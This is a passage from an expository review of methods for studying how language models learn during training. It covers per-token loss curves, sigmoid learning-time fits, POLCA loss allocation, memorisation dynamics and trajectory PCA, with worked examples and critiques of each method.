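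They tested the method on a small network that learned to add three-digit numbers, using the losses on 5,000 digits of the answers. Clustering the raw loss curves mostly grouped digits by their position in the answer and did not isolate the digits that require carrying. Carries made up at most 51.4 percent of any cluster, or 52.4 percent when clustering by change in loss. These shares are little higher than position alone would produce, since 45 percent of tens digits and 49.5 percent of hundreds digits receive a carry when the digits being added are random. POLCA, which splits each token's loss change among directions in weight space, separated the carries far better.

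In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, clustering the raw loss curves revealed only one simple skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens. The clusters' average curves showed no sudden drops except very early in training. The individual curves may still have had later drops, because averaging over a cluster can hide them just as averaging over the whole text does.

### Fitting a learning time to each token

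Instead of grouping the curves, researchers can fit a sigmoid to each one. Wang, whose *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* recovered the average loss from such fits, used the formula

loss at step t ≈ final loss + Δ × [1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(t − τ)))].

The learning time τ is the midpoint of the drop, the sharpness λ is how abrupt the drop is, and Δ is its size. The loss falls fastest at τ, by Δλ/4 per step, and the middle 80 percent of the drop takes about 4.4/λ steps. For a drop of 2 nats with a sharpness of 0.01, the loss falls by at most 0.005 nats per step, and the middle 80 percent takes about 440 steps.

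Wang applied this to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code. The learning times roughly followed a power law. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, but it continued to learn some throughout training. When Wang sorted the tokens into 40 groups by learning time and aligned the drops in their losses, the groups' average curves had very similar shapes. The slope of the overall loss therefore depended mainly on how many tokens' losses were dropping at the time.

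The median drop was about 0.8 nats, which slightly more than doubles the probability of the correct token. Most of these events are therefore moderate improvements, and few resemble a switch from failure to success.

Wang uses the sigmoid to extract the main event from a noisy curve and does not claim that learning follows it exactly. The fit gives a learning time even for a curve that declines steadily or only fluctuates. When averaged, the fitted curves closely match the average loss, but this is a weak test of the individual fits because their errors largely cancel. The example curves show clear drops in every part of training, but Wang chose them for their strong signal.

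Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *Rho-1*, give a rough idea of how common falling losses are. They trained TinyLlama, a pretrained language model with about one billion parameters, on 15 billion more tokens of mathematical web text. At checkpoints saved every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens. The loss fell notably on 26 percent of them, stayed low on 51 percent, stayed high on 11 percent and rose on 12 percent. Wang's fits also allow for rising losses. These categories describe the overall trend and do not show how abrupt the changes were. Many of the losses that stayed low or high also fluctuated considerably.

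### Do the curves repeat across training runs?

A drop in only one training run could be an accident of the random seed or the data order. Wang compared three runs with different seeds and found similar timing for the same tokens, but showed this only for representative examples.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) had earlier measured the agreement on a much larger scale in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained five models of 124 million parameters, each with its own seed and data order, and saved 222 checkpoints per run, every 100 steps at first and every 25,000 by the end. At each checkpoint, they recorded the loss on one million tokens of text that the models had not trained on. They then fitted each token's losses with a curve flexible enough to rise and fall several times.

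A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93 percent of other tokens. Even sudden rises and falls often recurred at similar points in training. Each run used the same mixture of text throughout, but in a different order, so a particular batch cannot explain a change that recurs at the same point in every run. Chang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn some things only after it has learned others. That would fit mechanisms that build on each other, as induction heads build on previous-token heads, but the curves don't identify the mechanisms.

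Token frequency is also a simpler explanation for the agreement between runs. Chang and colleagues defined a token's age of acquisition as the point in training where its fitted curve first gets halfway from random guessing to its lowest value. Frequency in the training text alone explained 76 percent of the variation in this age, measured on a logarithmic scale of training steps. Adding five other properties, including how predictable the token was from the four before it, raised this to only 78 percent. Two tokens can therefore be learned at the same time simply because they are equally common.

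Wang also found that models learned frequent tokens earlier, tokens that required a long context later, and tokens in code later than those in general web text. Learning times also depend on the training mixture. Wang identified the text with the most tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800 of a reference run. Giving this text more weight from step 2,000 onwards made the validation loss fall 11 percent faster. In a synthetic arithmetic task, the order in which a network learned the examples correlated at 0.87 between two training mixtures, with more scatter among the examples it learned late. The order of learning is thus fairly stable, but the exact timing of a late drop is less reliable.

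A token's age of acquisition is based on progress towards its own lowest loss, however high that is, so a token can have an early age even if the model never learns to predict it well. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were very unlikely given the preceding words but had some of the earliest ages of acquisition. For 89 percent of them, the loss reached its lowest point within the first 1,000 steps, then rose substantially and kept fluctuating. For 96 percent of them, the loss never improved on random guessing by more than 5 percent.

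### Tokens that need several skills

Michaud and colleagues' quantization model gives a theoretical reason to expect drops throughout training. It assumes that a network learns a list of indivisible skills, which they call quanta, and that it either has a skill or lacks it. Suppose that each token needs exactly one skill, and that the share of tokens that need skill k is proportional to 1/k^(α+1). Learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. After the network has learned the n most common skills,

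average loss ≈ a + C × (b − a) / n^α,

where C is a constant that depends on α. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it occurs, the number of skills grows with training time t as t^(1/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, ten times as much training gives the network about 5.2 times as many skills and removes about half of the loss above a.

To find such skills in a real language model, Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by their gradients. A token's gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that token. If two predictions use the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, measured the angle between each pair of gradients, and used these angles to sort the tokens into clusters. The version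 they illustrate has 400 clusters.

Many but not all of the clusters made sense. Most contained repeated predictions of one token, usually for similar reasons. One contained continuations of number sequences, where the correct tokens differ but the rule is the same. The method used only the finished model, so it did not show when these skills appeared. It could complement the loss curves, because tokens that share both a learning time and a gradient direction are more likely to depend on the same mechanism than tokens that share only a learning time.

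Both kinds of clustering work less well on tokens that take several skills to predict. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes, and call tokens that take one skill monogenic. They compared models of different sizes and found that the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes rather than just one, which suggests that most tokens are polygenic.

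A single sigmoid can give a misleading date for such a token. Suppose its loss drops by 1 nat at step 8,000 and by another 1 nat at step 12,000 of a 20,000-step run. The best-fitting sigmoid has its midpoint at step 10,000, when the loss isn't changing. Clustering has a similar problem, because the token belongs with two groups but HDBSCAN assigns it to one or labels it noise. Principal-component analysis of the same losses can instead describe each curve as a mixture of several shared patterns.

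Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that the discrete skills may not exist. They had only one training run per model size, so the sharp jumps they saw on some tokens could be noise, and what looks like many small skills could be one smooth process. The agreement across Chang and colleagues' five runs makes noise an unlikely explanation for many of the jumps during training, but it does not show that the underlying learning is discrete.

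### From a cluster of drops to a mechanism

If the losses of a group of tokens drop together in every run, that is good evidence that something changed, but much weaker evidence that a mechanism formed, because drops are common. If one million tokens each have one learning time, spread over 222 checkpoints, an average of about 4,500 fall between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, even if no two tokens share a mechanism. To be good evidence of a mechanism, the tokens in a group therefore need to have something in common besides their timing and frequency.

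Disturbances in training can also move many curves at once. One of Chang and colleagues' models had a small, temporary rise in loss about halfway through training, while its predictions became less similar to the other models'. Clustering by absolute change would be especially likely to group the affected tokens, even though no mechanism had formed.

A drop in loss can also mean that the network has memorised a phrase. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied sequences that the one-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorised by the end of training. They counted a sequence as memorised if the model could reproduce its next 32 tokens exactly from the first 32. By step 256, the loss on memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data had separated from the loss on comparable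 sequences that the model did not memorise. For rarer sequences, the losses had separated by step 1,000, less than 1 percent of the way through training.

Xu found that induction circuits form at about the same stage in models of this size, so timing alone can't distinguish copying from memorisation. Timing can't distinguish memorisation from grammar either. By step 10,000, the model's top guess was correct for more than 80 percent of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost twice the rate for other sequences, and its score on a basic grammar test reached its first plateau at around the same step.

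Memorisation can also appear late. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses a model could reproduce during training. Some became extractable when the model was not training on them, and some that it could no longer reproduce became extractable again when later training text shared short token sequences with them. A drop in loss long after the network last trained on a phrase can therefore reflect memorisation.

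Models can also memorise a string while their average loss improves. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) reports that training a 2.7-billion-parameter model only on a random string raised its loss on ordinary text from about 2.4 to between 15 and 30. Models trained on random strings embedded in ordinary text memorised the strings in the same way, but their loss on ordinary text fell.

Held-out evaluation text helps rule out memorisation, but common quotations and standard phrases can occur in both the training and evaluation sets. A stronger check is to change the wording while preserving the rule, for example by substituting new names or numbers. If the loss on the altered text drops at the same checkpoint, memorising the original phrase can't explain the drop. The test for induction heads uses random strings for the same reason.

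The absence of a sudden drop in the loss doesn't show that no mechanism formed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", where the model has to choose between the two names. The model's accuracy fell below chance and later recovered, while its average loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000. The losses on the names could reveal this reversal, but only if the evaluation text contains enough such sentences. A skill that affects one token in 100,000 affects only about ten tokens in a million, far too few to form a cluster when the minimum size is 300.

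Even a large evaluation text reveals only mechanisms that change the network's predictions on that text. Chang and colleagues point out that a network can reach the same loss in different ways. For example, it might predict a word from its frequency at one checkpoint and from the meaning of the sentence at another.

Loss curves are therefore most useful for narrowing the search. A cluster shows researchers which period of training to check for changed components. It also gives them a set of tokens for testing those components, since ablating the right one should return the loss on these tokens to its earlier level.

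## How can the loss on one token be split when it depends on several skills?

In the sum 907 + 526 = 1433, the tens digit is 3 because 0 and 2 make 2 and the units carry a 1. A network that can add digits but can't carry will get this digit wrong. The loss on it therefore depends on at least two skills, which the network may learn at different times, and the raw loss curve mixes the effects of these skills. Michaud and colleagues call such a token polygenic.

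*Loss in the Crowd* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2024) introduced POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), which separates the skills by dividing the change in a token's loss among the directions in which the weights moved. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to many weights, such as raising one by 0.6 and lowering another by 0.8. If learning to add moves the weights along one direction and learning to carry moves them along another, each skill gets its own loss curve.

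### Dividing up a change in loss

POLCA adapts loss change allocation, or LCA, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, developed to find out which weights do the learning. Between two nearby points in training,

credit of a weight = slope of the loss along that weight × distance the weight moved.

A weight that moves where the loss is flat gets no credit, and neither does a weight that stays still on a steep slope. If the steps are small, the credits of all the weights add up to the change in loss. A negative credit means the weight helped lower the loss. In small image classifiers, Lan and colleagues found that only 50 to 58 percent of the weights helped at a typical training step. Most weights alternated between helping and hurting, so the curve of a single weight's credit is very noisy.

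POLCA calculates the credit for one token instead of the whole dataset, and for any direction instead of a single weight. It also corrects for curvature:

credit = slope × movement + ½ × curvature × movement².

All three quantities are measured along the chosen direction, and the slope and curvature are those of the token's own loss. The correction accounts for the change in slope as the weights move. Suppose the slope is −2 at one checkpoint and −1 at the next, and the weights move by 0.1 in between. The starting slope alone gives a credit of −0.20 nats. The curvature is 10, so the correction adds 0.05 and the credit becomes −0.15 nats.

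Calculating the curvature for every token would take too much compute, so Kangaslahti and colleagues estimate it from the average curvature over the data, scaled by how much the token's slope changed compared with the average slope. In their addition experiment, the correction made almost no difference to the curves.

Adding up the credits from checkpoint to checkpoint gives a projected loss curve for each token along each direction. HDBSCAN then clusters the curves separately for each direction. A token can therefore belong to different groups along different directions, which clustering its raw loss doesn't allow.

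### Choosing the directions

A network with 9 million weights has 9 million independent directions, of which POLCA uses a few dozen. At the first checkpoint, it finds the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, the leading eigenvector of the Hessian. At each later checkpoint, it finds the most sharply curved direction perpendicular to those it has already found. It then discards any direction along which the average projected loss rose over training.

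Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) reported in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly within a few high-curvature directions. This suggested that most learning might happen there too, which is the reason for choosing those directions.

Later experiments contradict this. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, trained small networks until the gradient lay almost entirely in the high-curvature directions, then restricted every update to those directions. The training loss stopped falling. When they removed those directions from each update instead, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training.

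Song and colleagues explain this with a loss shaped like a narrow valley, for example ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slope is 10 along x and only 0.5 along y, so the gradient points almost entirely along x. But y accounts for more of the loss, 0.125 compared with 0.05 for x. Random differences between training batches keep pushing the weights up the steep walls, and most of each update only brings them back. The lasting reduction in loss comes from movement along the valley floor. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) likewise argues that the steep directions mainly affect how the curvature changes during training and do little to reduce the loss.

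The objection only partly applies to POLCA. Song and colleagues recalculated the high-curvature directions at every step, whereas POLCA keeps each direction for all of training, and the network may make real progress along it before or after the checkpoint where it was sharpest. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect the sharpest directions to reflect oscillation, so they add more directions and discard those that don't lower the loss, but they don't report how much of the total loss change their directions cover. LCA's credits add up to the total change if it includes every weight, but POLCA's may not, because it leaves out nearly all directions.

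### A worked example

In this example, a token's loss starts at 3 nats and only two directions affect it. The slopes in the table are averages over each interval between checkpoints, so they need no correction for curvature.

| Interval | Direction 1: slope × movement | Direction 2: slope × movement | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −4.0 × 0.12 = −0.48 | −0.2 × 0.10 = −0.02 | 2.5 |
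| 1 to 2 | −3.0 × 0.15 = −0.45 | −0.5 × 0.10 = −0.05 | 2.0 |
| 2 to 3 | −0.5 × 0.10 = −0.05 | −3.0 × 0.15 = −0.45 | 1.5 |
| 3 to 4 | −0.2 × 0.10 = −0.02 | −4.0 × 0.12 = −0.48 | 1.0 |

The token's loss falls in a straight line, by 0.5 nats per interval, even though direction 1 makes 93 percent of its contribution before checkpoint 2 and direction 2 makes 93 percent of its contribution after that checkpoint. The loss curve alone doesn't show these two events. With more directions, or with one that raises the loss while another lowers it, the total can be much flatter than any single direction's contribution.

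### Dating a breakthrough

Kangaslahti and colleagues call a sudden change in a curve a breakthrough and date it by its greatest acceleration. For a curve f and a time window Δ, the date is the step t with the highest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)].

This is the change over the next window minus the change over the last one. In the example, with a window of one checkpoint, the expression for the total loss is zero throughout. For direction 1 it is 0.03, 0.40 and 0.03 at checkpoints 1, 2 and 3, so the date is checkpoint 2, where it is largest.

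But direction 1's drop ends at checkpoint 2. Kangaslahti and colleagues say the formula finds the start of a breakthrough, which is true when the curve rises. On a falling curve, the formula's value is lowest where the drop starts and highest where it levels off. For example, direction 2's drop starts at checkpoint 2, where the value is −0.40. The formula as printed therefore gives dates that are late by roughly the length of the drop.

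A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average date of its tokens falls after the raw average loss has flattened out. In the addition experiment, the loss flattened out at step 1,000 of 10,000. A drop that began before step 1,000 and levelled off afterwards would count as hidden.

The definition also sets no minimum size for a breakthrough. Every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, even one that contains only noise. The dates of purely noisy curves would be scattered over the whole run and average about 5,000, so a cluster of such curves would count as having a hidden breakthrough.

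### The addition experiment

Kangaslahti and colleagues applied POLCA to their three-layer transformer, which has 9 million parameters and adds three-digit numbers. They tracked 5,000 output tokens (the four digits of each of 1,250 sums) at least every 20 steps. They added a new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. They knew which digits receive a carry, so they could check whether any cluster isolated those digits.

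The table shows the highest purity, meaning the largest share of carries in any one cluster, and the share of clusters with a hidden breakthrough. The purity scores leave out clusters that are mostly carries into the thousands, because those carries only require the network to predict a 1.

| Curves clustered | Highest purity for carries | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.514 | 0 |
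| Change in raw loss | 0.524 | 0 |
| LCA, single weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA without the curvature correction | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

The first direction mainly separated the thousands digit, and the second produced a cluster in which 90 percent of the tokens were carries. The purest cluster contained 74 percent of all carries, not counting tokens that HDBSCAN labelled noise.

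POLCA had many more chances than raw loss to find a pure cluster, since it clusters the tokens once per direction and raw loss is clustered only once. But luck can't explain a purity of 0.973, because a random group of 150 tens and hundreds digits (the minimum cluster size) would be about 47 percent carries, give or take 4 percentage points. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the clustering settings and the type of direction by how well they worked on this task, so the result is probably close to the best POLCA can do.

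Random directions reached a purity of 0.902, so most of the improvement over raw loss comes from splitting the loss at all, and choosing high-curvature directions adds comparatively little. The comparison with LCA is also weaker evidence than it seems, because LCA was applied only to the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training, while each POLCA direction, even a random one, combines millions of weights.

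Part of the purity may come from the tokens that Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded. For each direction, they removed every token whose projected loss rose over training, on average 2,361 of the 5,000. If projected loss falls on carries and rises on other digits, this step alone would leave mostly carries, regardless of when their loss dropped. The paper doesn't give the share of carries after this step and before clustering, which would show how much of the purity comes from discarding tokens.

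High curvature matters much more for hidden breakthroughs. Random directions produced them in only 3.1 percent of clusters, so the dating rule doesn't find them everywhere. But random directions are an incomplete control. The weights oscillate most along high-curvature directions, and late oscillation could also produce late dates.

### The English experiment

For the 40-million-parameter Wikipedia model, Kangaslahti and colleagues used 30 directions and discarded 4 along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, they removed tokens whose projected loss rose, an average of 6,656 of the 12,600.

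No one knows in advance which skills such a network learns, so the clusters needed labels. A program tagged each token and the three before it by part of speech, such as noun or punctuation. For each of these four positions, it looked for the smallest set of tags that covered 70 percent of the cluster. A label counted as simple if it needed at most two tags. For example, if more than 70 percent of the tokens in a cluster followed a comma, its label would be "one token after punctuation". The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using the most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest the cluster's centre.

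Twenty-two of the 26 directions had at least one cluster with a simple label. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another direction separated appositives from similar noun phrases, such as items in a list. An appositive is a phrase that renames the noun before it, as in "Paris, the capital of France". When the projected loss fell for one of these two groups, it rose for the other, which suggests that the same change in the weights helped with one construction and hurt with the other. In many clusters, the projected loss changed suddenly while the raw loss stayed smooth.

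This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment because there was no right answer to compare with. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report how many simple labels random directions would give on the same text. A cluster consisting mostly of one common word would get a simple label whether or not its tokens depend on a single skill. The labels can also miss skills. Tokens that depend on a fact stated earlier in the text might not share a part of speech, and the method would then treat their cluster as uninterpretable.

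### Does a direction correspond to a mechanism?

POLCA assumes that tokens whose loss changes at the same time along the same direction depend on the same skill. However, the calculation itself produces part of this shared timing. Each credit is the token's slope multiplied by the movement of the weights, which is the same for every token. If the weights suddenly move a long way along one direction, the projected loss of every token with a slope in that direction changes at that moment. Shared timing is therefore weaker evidence of a shared skill in POLCA than in raw loss curves.

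Some theoretical work supports linking directions to separate events. Barez and colleagues describe studies of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear processing. These networks learn different patterns linking inputs to outputs at different rates, so the loss alternates between slow improvement and rapid drops. But those patterns come from the data, and they may not match the directions in which a transformer's loss curves most sharply.

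Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that one direction may combine several concepts. They suggest that non-perpendicular directions might separate concepts better, and regard the best choice as an open question. Requiring perpendicular directions can split a skill, because a new direction captures only the part of the skill's required changes that doesn't overlap with earlier directions.

They also hope that a direction will show where in the weights a breakthrough happens and so identify the mechanism. They don't test this with interventions. One test would be to undo the network's movement along the carrying direction and see whether the network stops carrying but still adds correctly where no carry is needed.

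Related work has since tried such interventions. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaced the approximate credits with an exact formula for AdamW, a common training algorithm. The formula averages the slope along the path between two training steps. It also traces each contribution back to the training examples, which POLCA can't do. On a small transformer trained on modular addition, averaging over 100 points per step reproduced all of the network's answers, but averaging over 10 points reproduced only 74.8 percent, so small errors in the slopes can add up to a large error over a whole run.

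In *Don't Forget!* (2026), Eichin and colleagues used this approach on Pythia, simulating one training update at each saved checkpoint. They ranked the weights by how much each weight had lowered the loss on memorised sequences, then set the highest-ranked to zero. In the one-billion-parameter model, removing far less than a thousandth of the weights stopped almost all word-for-word recall while changing the loss on other sequences by less than 0.1 nats. Credits calculated from the first 2,000 steps were enough to find such weights. This is good evidence that dividing up the loss can help locate a mechanism.

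The same experiment shows why an intervention is necessary, since a part of the network can account for much of a drop in loss without containing the mechanism responsible. The weights with the most credit were mostly in the input embeddings, which turn each token into the numbers that the network processes. Setting those weights to zero damaged the model's other predictions as quickly as its recall. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the embeddings' large share was a by-product of training, and found the weights that mattered only after excluding the embeddings.

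Artificial tasks let researchers check the idea of separate skills against a known answer. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on tasks that each combine two yes-or-no calculations, one unique to the task and one shared with other tasks. The result of the unique calculation settles the answer half of the time. Otherwise, a network that has learned only that calculation has to guess, so its average loss should be half a bit, or 0.35 nats. In the task they highlight, the loss leveled off near this value, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared calculation. Raw loss alone can therefore reveal two skills if the network learns them far enough apart in training.

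Minniti and colleagues used another method to split the learning of a transformer that writes numbers out in English words. They measured how much training helped each prediction in each layer, then described these measurements with 13 factors, each of which either applies to a prediction or doesn't. Several factors can apply to the same prediction, as several POLCA directions can. Almost all the improvement associated with three of the factors came before the first saved checkpoint. For most of the others, it came between about steps 250 and 1,500. They caution that a sudden improvement on a task could come from one reusable computation or from several partly learned ones, and they leave open whether their factors correspond to mechanisms in the original network.

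POLCA's own results all come from networks with at most 40 million parameters, and its directions and curves both depend on frequent checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models will require fewer checkpoints and directions that take less compute to find, which would leave less signal for clustering. The random directions in the addition experiment suggest that such directions could still separate skills, but using random directions revealed almost none of the late breakthroughs that POLCA was designed to detect.

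## What does principal-component analysis of a network's outputs over training reveal?

Researchers can use trajectory PCA to plot a training run as a path in two or three dimensions. Each point is one checkpoint, and its position depends on the network's outputs for a fixed set of inputs. A bend means that a different combination of outputs has started to change, possibly because a new mechanism has formed. Like POLCA, the method splits training into directions, but it needs only the outputs, not the slope or curvature of the loss.

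### From a table of outputs to a path

The researcher runs every checkpoint on the same inputs and records the outputs in a table, with one row per checkpoint and one column per output. For a language model, one column could hold the logit of "Paris" after a particular sentence. The researcher then centres the table by subtracting each column's average over all checkpoints, so that only changes during training count. PCA finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most across checkpoints, which is called the first principal component. Each later component is the combination that varies most among those perpendicular to all earlier components. Every checkpoint has a score on each component, and plotting the first two scores shows the network's path through training.

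Suppose that a network has only two outputs, A and B, and learns A before B.

| Checkpoint | Output A | Output B | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.57 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | −0.57 |

Component 1 is the sum of the centred outputs A and B, divided by √2. It tracks overall progress and accounts for 78 percent of the variance. Component 2 is the centred A minus the centred B, also divided by √2. It shows how far A is ahead of B and accounts for the other 22 percent. The path rises until checkpoint 3 and then falls. The corner is where A stops changing and B starts.

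The calculation finds this corner without any description of what the network is learning. But each component mixes both outputs, so neither component has a simple meaning. In a real network, a component can mix millions of outputs, and the researcher has to work out what they have in common.

Olsson and colleagues, who linked induction heads to the abrupt improvement in in-context learning, were the first to use trajectory PCA on transformers. They filled the table with per-token losses instead of logits. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, the path in the plot of the first two components turned sharply while induction heads were forming. However, they had few checkpoints for their larger models, and a smooth curve looks like a corner if only one or two checkpoints fall within the bend.

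### Cusps, vertices and forms

In *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to use such bends to date events. This paper was the first version of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* and used the same small language model and regression network. They called the method essential dynamics, its name in research on protein motion. They kept three components, which accounted for 56, 15 and 7 percent of the variance in the language model and 65, 8 and 5 percent in the regression network. They then smoothed the path and plotted each pair of components.

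They looked for two kinds of feature in these plots. A cusp is a point where the path stops and leaves in a new direction, like the track of a car that drives forward, stops and reverses out at an angle. A vertex is smoother. At any point on a curve, one circle fits the curve best, matching both its direction and how tightly it bends. This circle usually changes from point to point, but at a vertex it stays almost the same for a short stretch, so the path closely follows the circle there. For example, the curve y = 1 − x² has a vertex at its peak, where the best-fitting circle has radius 1/2 and centre (0, 1/2).

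Hoogland and colleagues looked for steps at which all three plots had a cusp or a vertex and the centres agreed, so that a single point in three dimensions accounted for all three features. For a cusp, the centre is the cusp itself. They called such a point, together with its step, a form, and assigned no meaning to a feature that occurred in only one plot. The language model had forms at steps 7,000 and 17,700, and the regression network at steps 2,500, 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900. Several of these steps are close to stage boundaries identified with the learning coefficient.

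Every point in the space of components corresponds to a complete set of outputs, so a form describes a function that the network approaches for a while but never computes. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that this function is a heuristic, a rough rule that is easy to learn and partly right for some inputs. In their explanation, the network first learns the heuristic quickly and everything else slowly. Once the heuristic offers no further improvement, the network's distance from that function stops changing, while the overall loss continues to fall. This would explain how an event could appear in the path without a plateau in the loss.

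They interpreted the language model's two forms by looking at their most extreme outputs. The form at step 7,000 gave high values mostly where the next token began a new word and low values where it continued the current one, which is roughly a rule to keep words short. But this form's coordinates on the three components are 99, −5 and 14, so about 98 percent of its squared length lies along the first component. That component singled out the same kinds of tokens, so the form reveals little beyond it.

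The form at step 17,700 is more informative. Its highest values fell disproportionately on tokens that an induction head can predict, such as the end of "Europa" when the name appears for the second time, 56 tokens after the first. The second component alone showed this pattern less clearly. The pattern is good evidence that the network's use of repeated text was changing around that step, but it doesn't show which part of the network was responsible. The regression network's forms were not interpreted.

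The paper's formal definition of a form is also too broad. It requires only that a sphere around the form fit the path very closely at one step. A sphere has four adjustable numbers, three for its centre and one for its radius, which are enough to achieve that fit at almost any point on a curve in three dimensions. Nearly every step of training therefore has a form under this definition.

The working definition, which requires the centres to match in all three plots, is far stricter. The paper's appendix derives three conditions from it and checks the first against the data. Together, the first two imply that none of the three scores can be changing when a form occurs, yet Hoogland and colleagues report that the path as a whole never stops. The forms must therefore be approximate. For example, at the step 7,000 form, the path's score on the first component was 109, but the check required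 99. Such near-agreement could still be meaningful, but only if paths without events rarely come as close.

### A random walk also turns

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a path can have smooth, regular bends even when nothing happens along it. They studied a random walk, in which a point moves at each step in a random direction that is independent of all earlier steps. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, then for a long walk of n steps,

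score on component k at step t ∝ (1/k) × cos(πkt/n),

share of the variance on component k = 6 / (π²k²).

In a random walk, points are similar only if they are close in time. The largest contrast is therefore between the start and the end, and the first component is half a cosine wave that runs from one to the other. The next largest is between the middle and the two ends, so the second component is a full wave. If the first component starts at 1, its scores at five evenly spaced points from start to end are 1, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1. The second component's scores at the same points are 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. A plot of the second component against the first follows the parabola y = x² − 1/2, which turns exactly halfway through the walk.

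This is nearly the shape of the path in the two-output example, where the turn marked a real event. It also has a vertex in Hoogland and colleagues' sense, since they illustrate a vertex with a parabola. At its midpoint, an ideal random walk passes much of the test for a form. The plots of components 1 and 2 and of components 2 and 3 both have a vertex there, and the centres match. The walk fails the test only in the plot of components 1 and 3, where it crosses the centre in a straight line.

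The variance shares don't settle the matter either.

| Path | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| Language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| Regression network | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.78 |

A random walk in thousands of dimensions has more than 78 percent of its variance in its first three principal components, so a 78 percent share is not evidence that training follows a simple course. The language model's shares are almost the same as the random walk's. The regression network's second component is much smaller than the walk's, so a random walk describes its path less well.

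These results hold for any distribution of random steps that averages zero and spreads over many dimensions. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed walks with momentum, where each step partly repeats the last one, and found the same variance shares when the walk is long. If a force pulls the point back towards a minimum, as the gradient does in training, the components are still waves, but the variance is spread more evenly among them. If the walk drifts steadily in one direction, the first component follows the drift and the others behave like those of an ordinary walk. They measured the variance shares for a simple image classifier and for ResNet-50, a large image-recognition network, and both resembled those of a random walk with drift. They analysed weights, which drift more than outputs do, but the mathematics applies to any path of this kind.

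A turn in the path, a smooth curve or a high share of variance would look much the same if no mechanism had formed. This objection doesn't imply that training is a random walk, since the loss falls and the network learns.

### Telling a real turn from an artefact

Changing the spacing of the checkpoints can help test whether a turn in the plot reflects a real event in training. A random walk with equally large steps between checkpoints turns halfway through the list of checkpoints, whatever happened at that point in training. If a turn comes from the spacing, it should move to a different training step when the spacing changes, but a turn caused by a real event should stay where it is. In the two-output example, adding checkpoints rotates and shifts the plot, but the corner stays at the training step where A stops changing and B starts.

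If a network's outputs follow a random walk over a 12,000-step run and the checkpoints are evenly spaced, the PCA path turns at step 6,000. If the researcher instead keeps a checkpoint every 10 steps up to step 3,000 and every 90 steps after that, the turn moves to step 3,000. The middle checkpoint is then at step 2,000, but the turn comes later because the outputs change more over the longer intervals.

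The language model's forms don't fit the simplest random walk. Hoogland and colleagues used evenly spaced checkpoints for most of their analysis of a 50,000-step run. With that spacing, a walk with equal steps would turn at step 25,000, well after both forms. Two forms also require at least two vertices or cusps in the plot of the first two components. An ideal walk has only one vertex there, although noise can add small ones.

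But a more realistic walk can turn earlier. Networks usually change faster early in training than later. If a walk's random steps are three times as long in the first quarter of the run as afterward, its turn comes exactly at the end of that quarter. In a run of 50,000 steps, that is step 12,500, between the language model's two forms. A drop in the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, could have a similar effect. The turn would then reflect a real change in training, but not a new mechanism.

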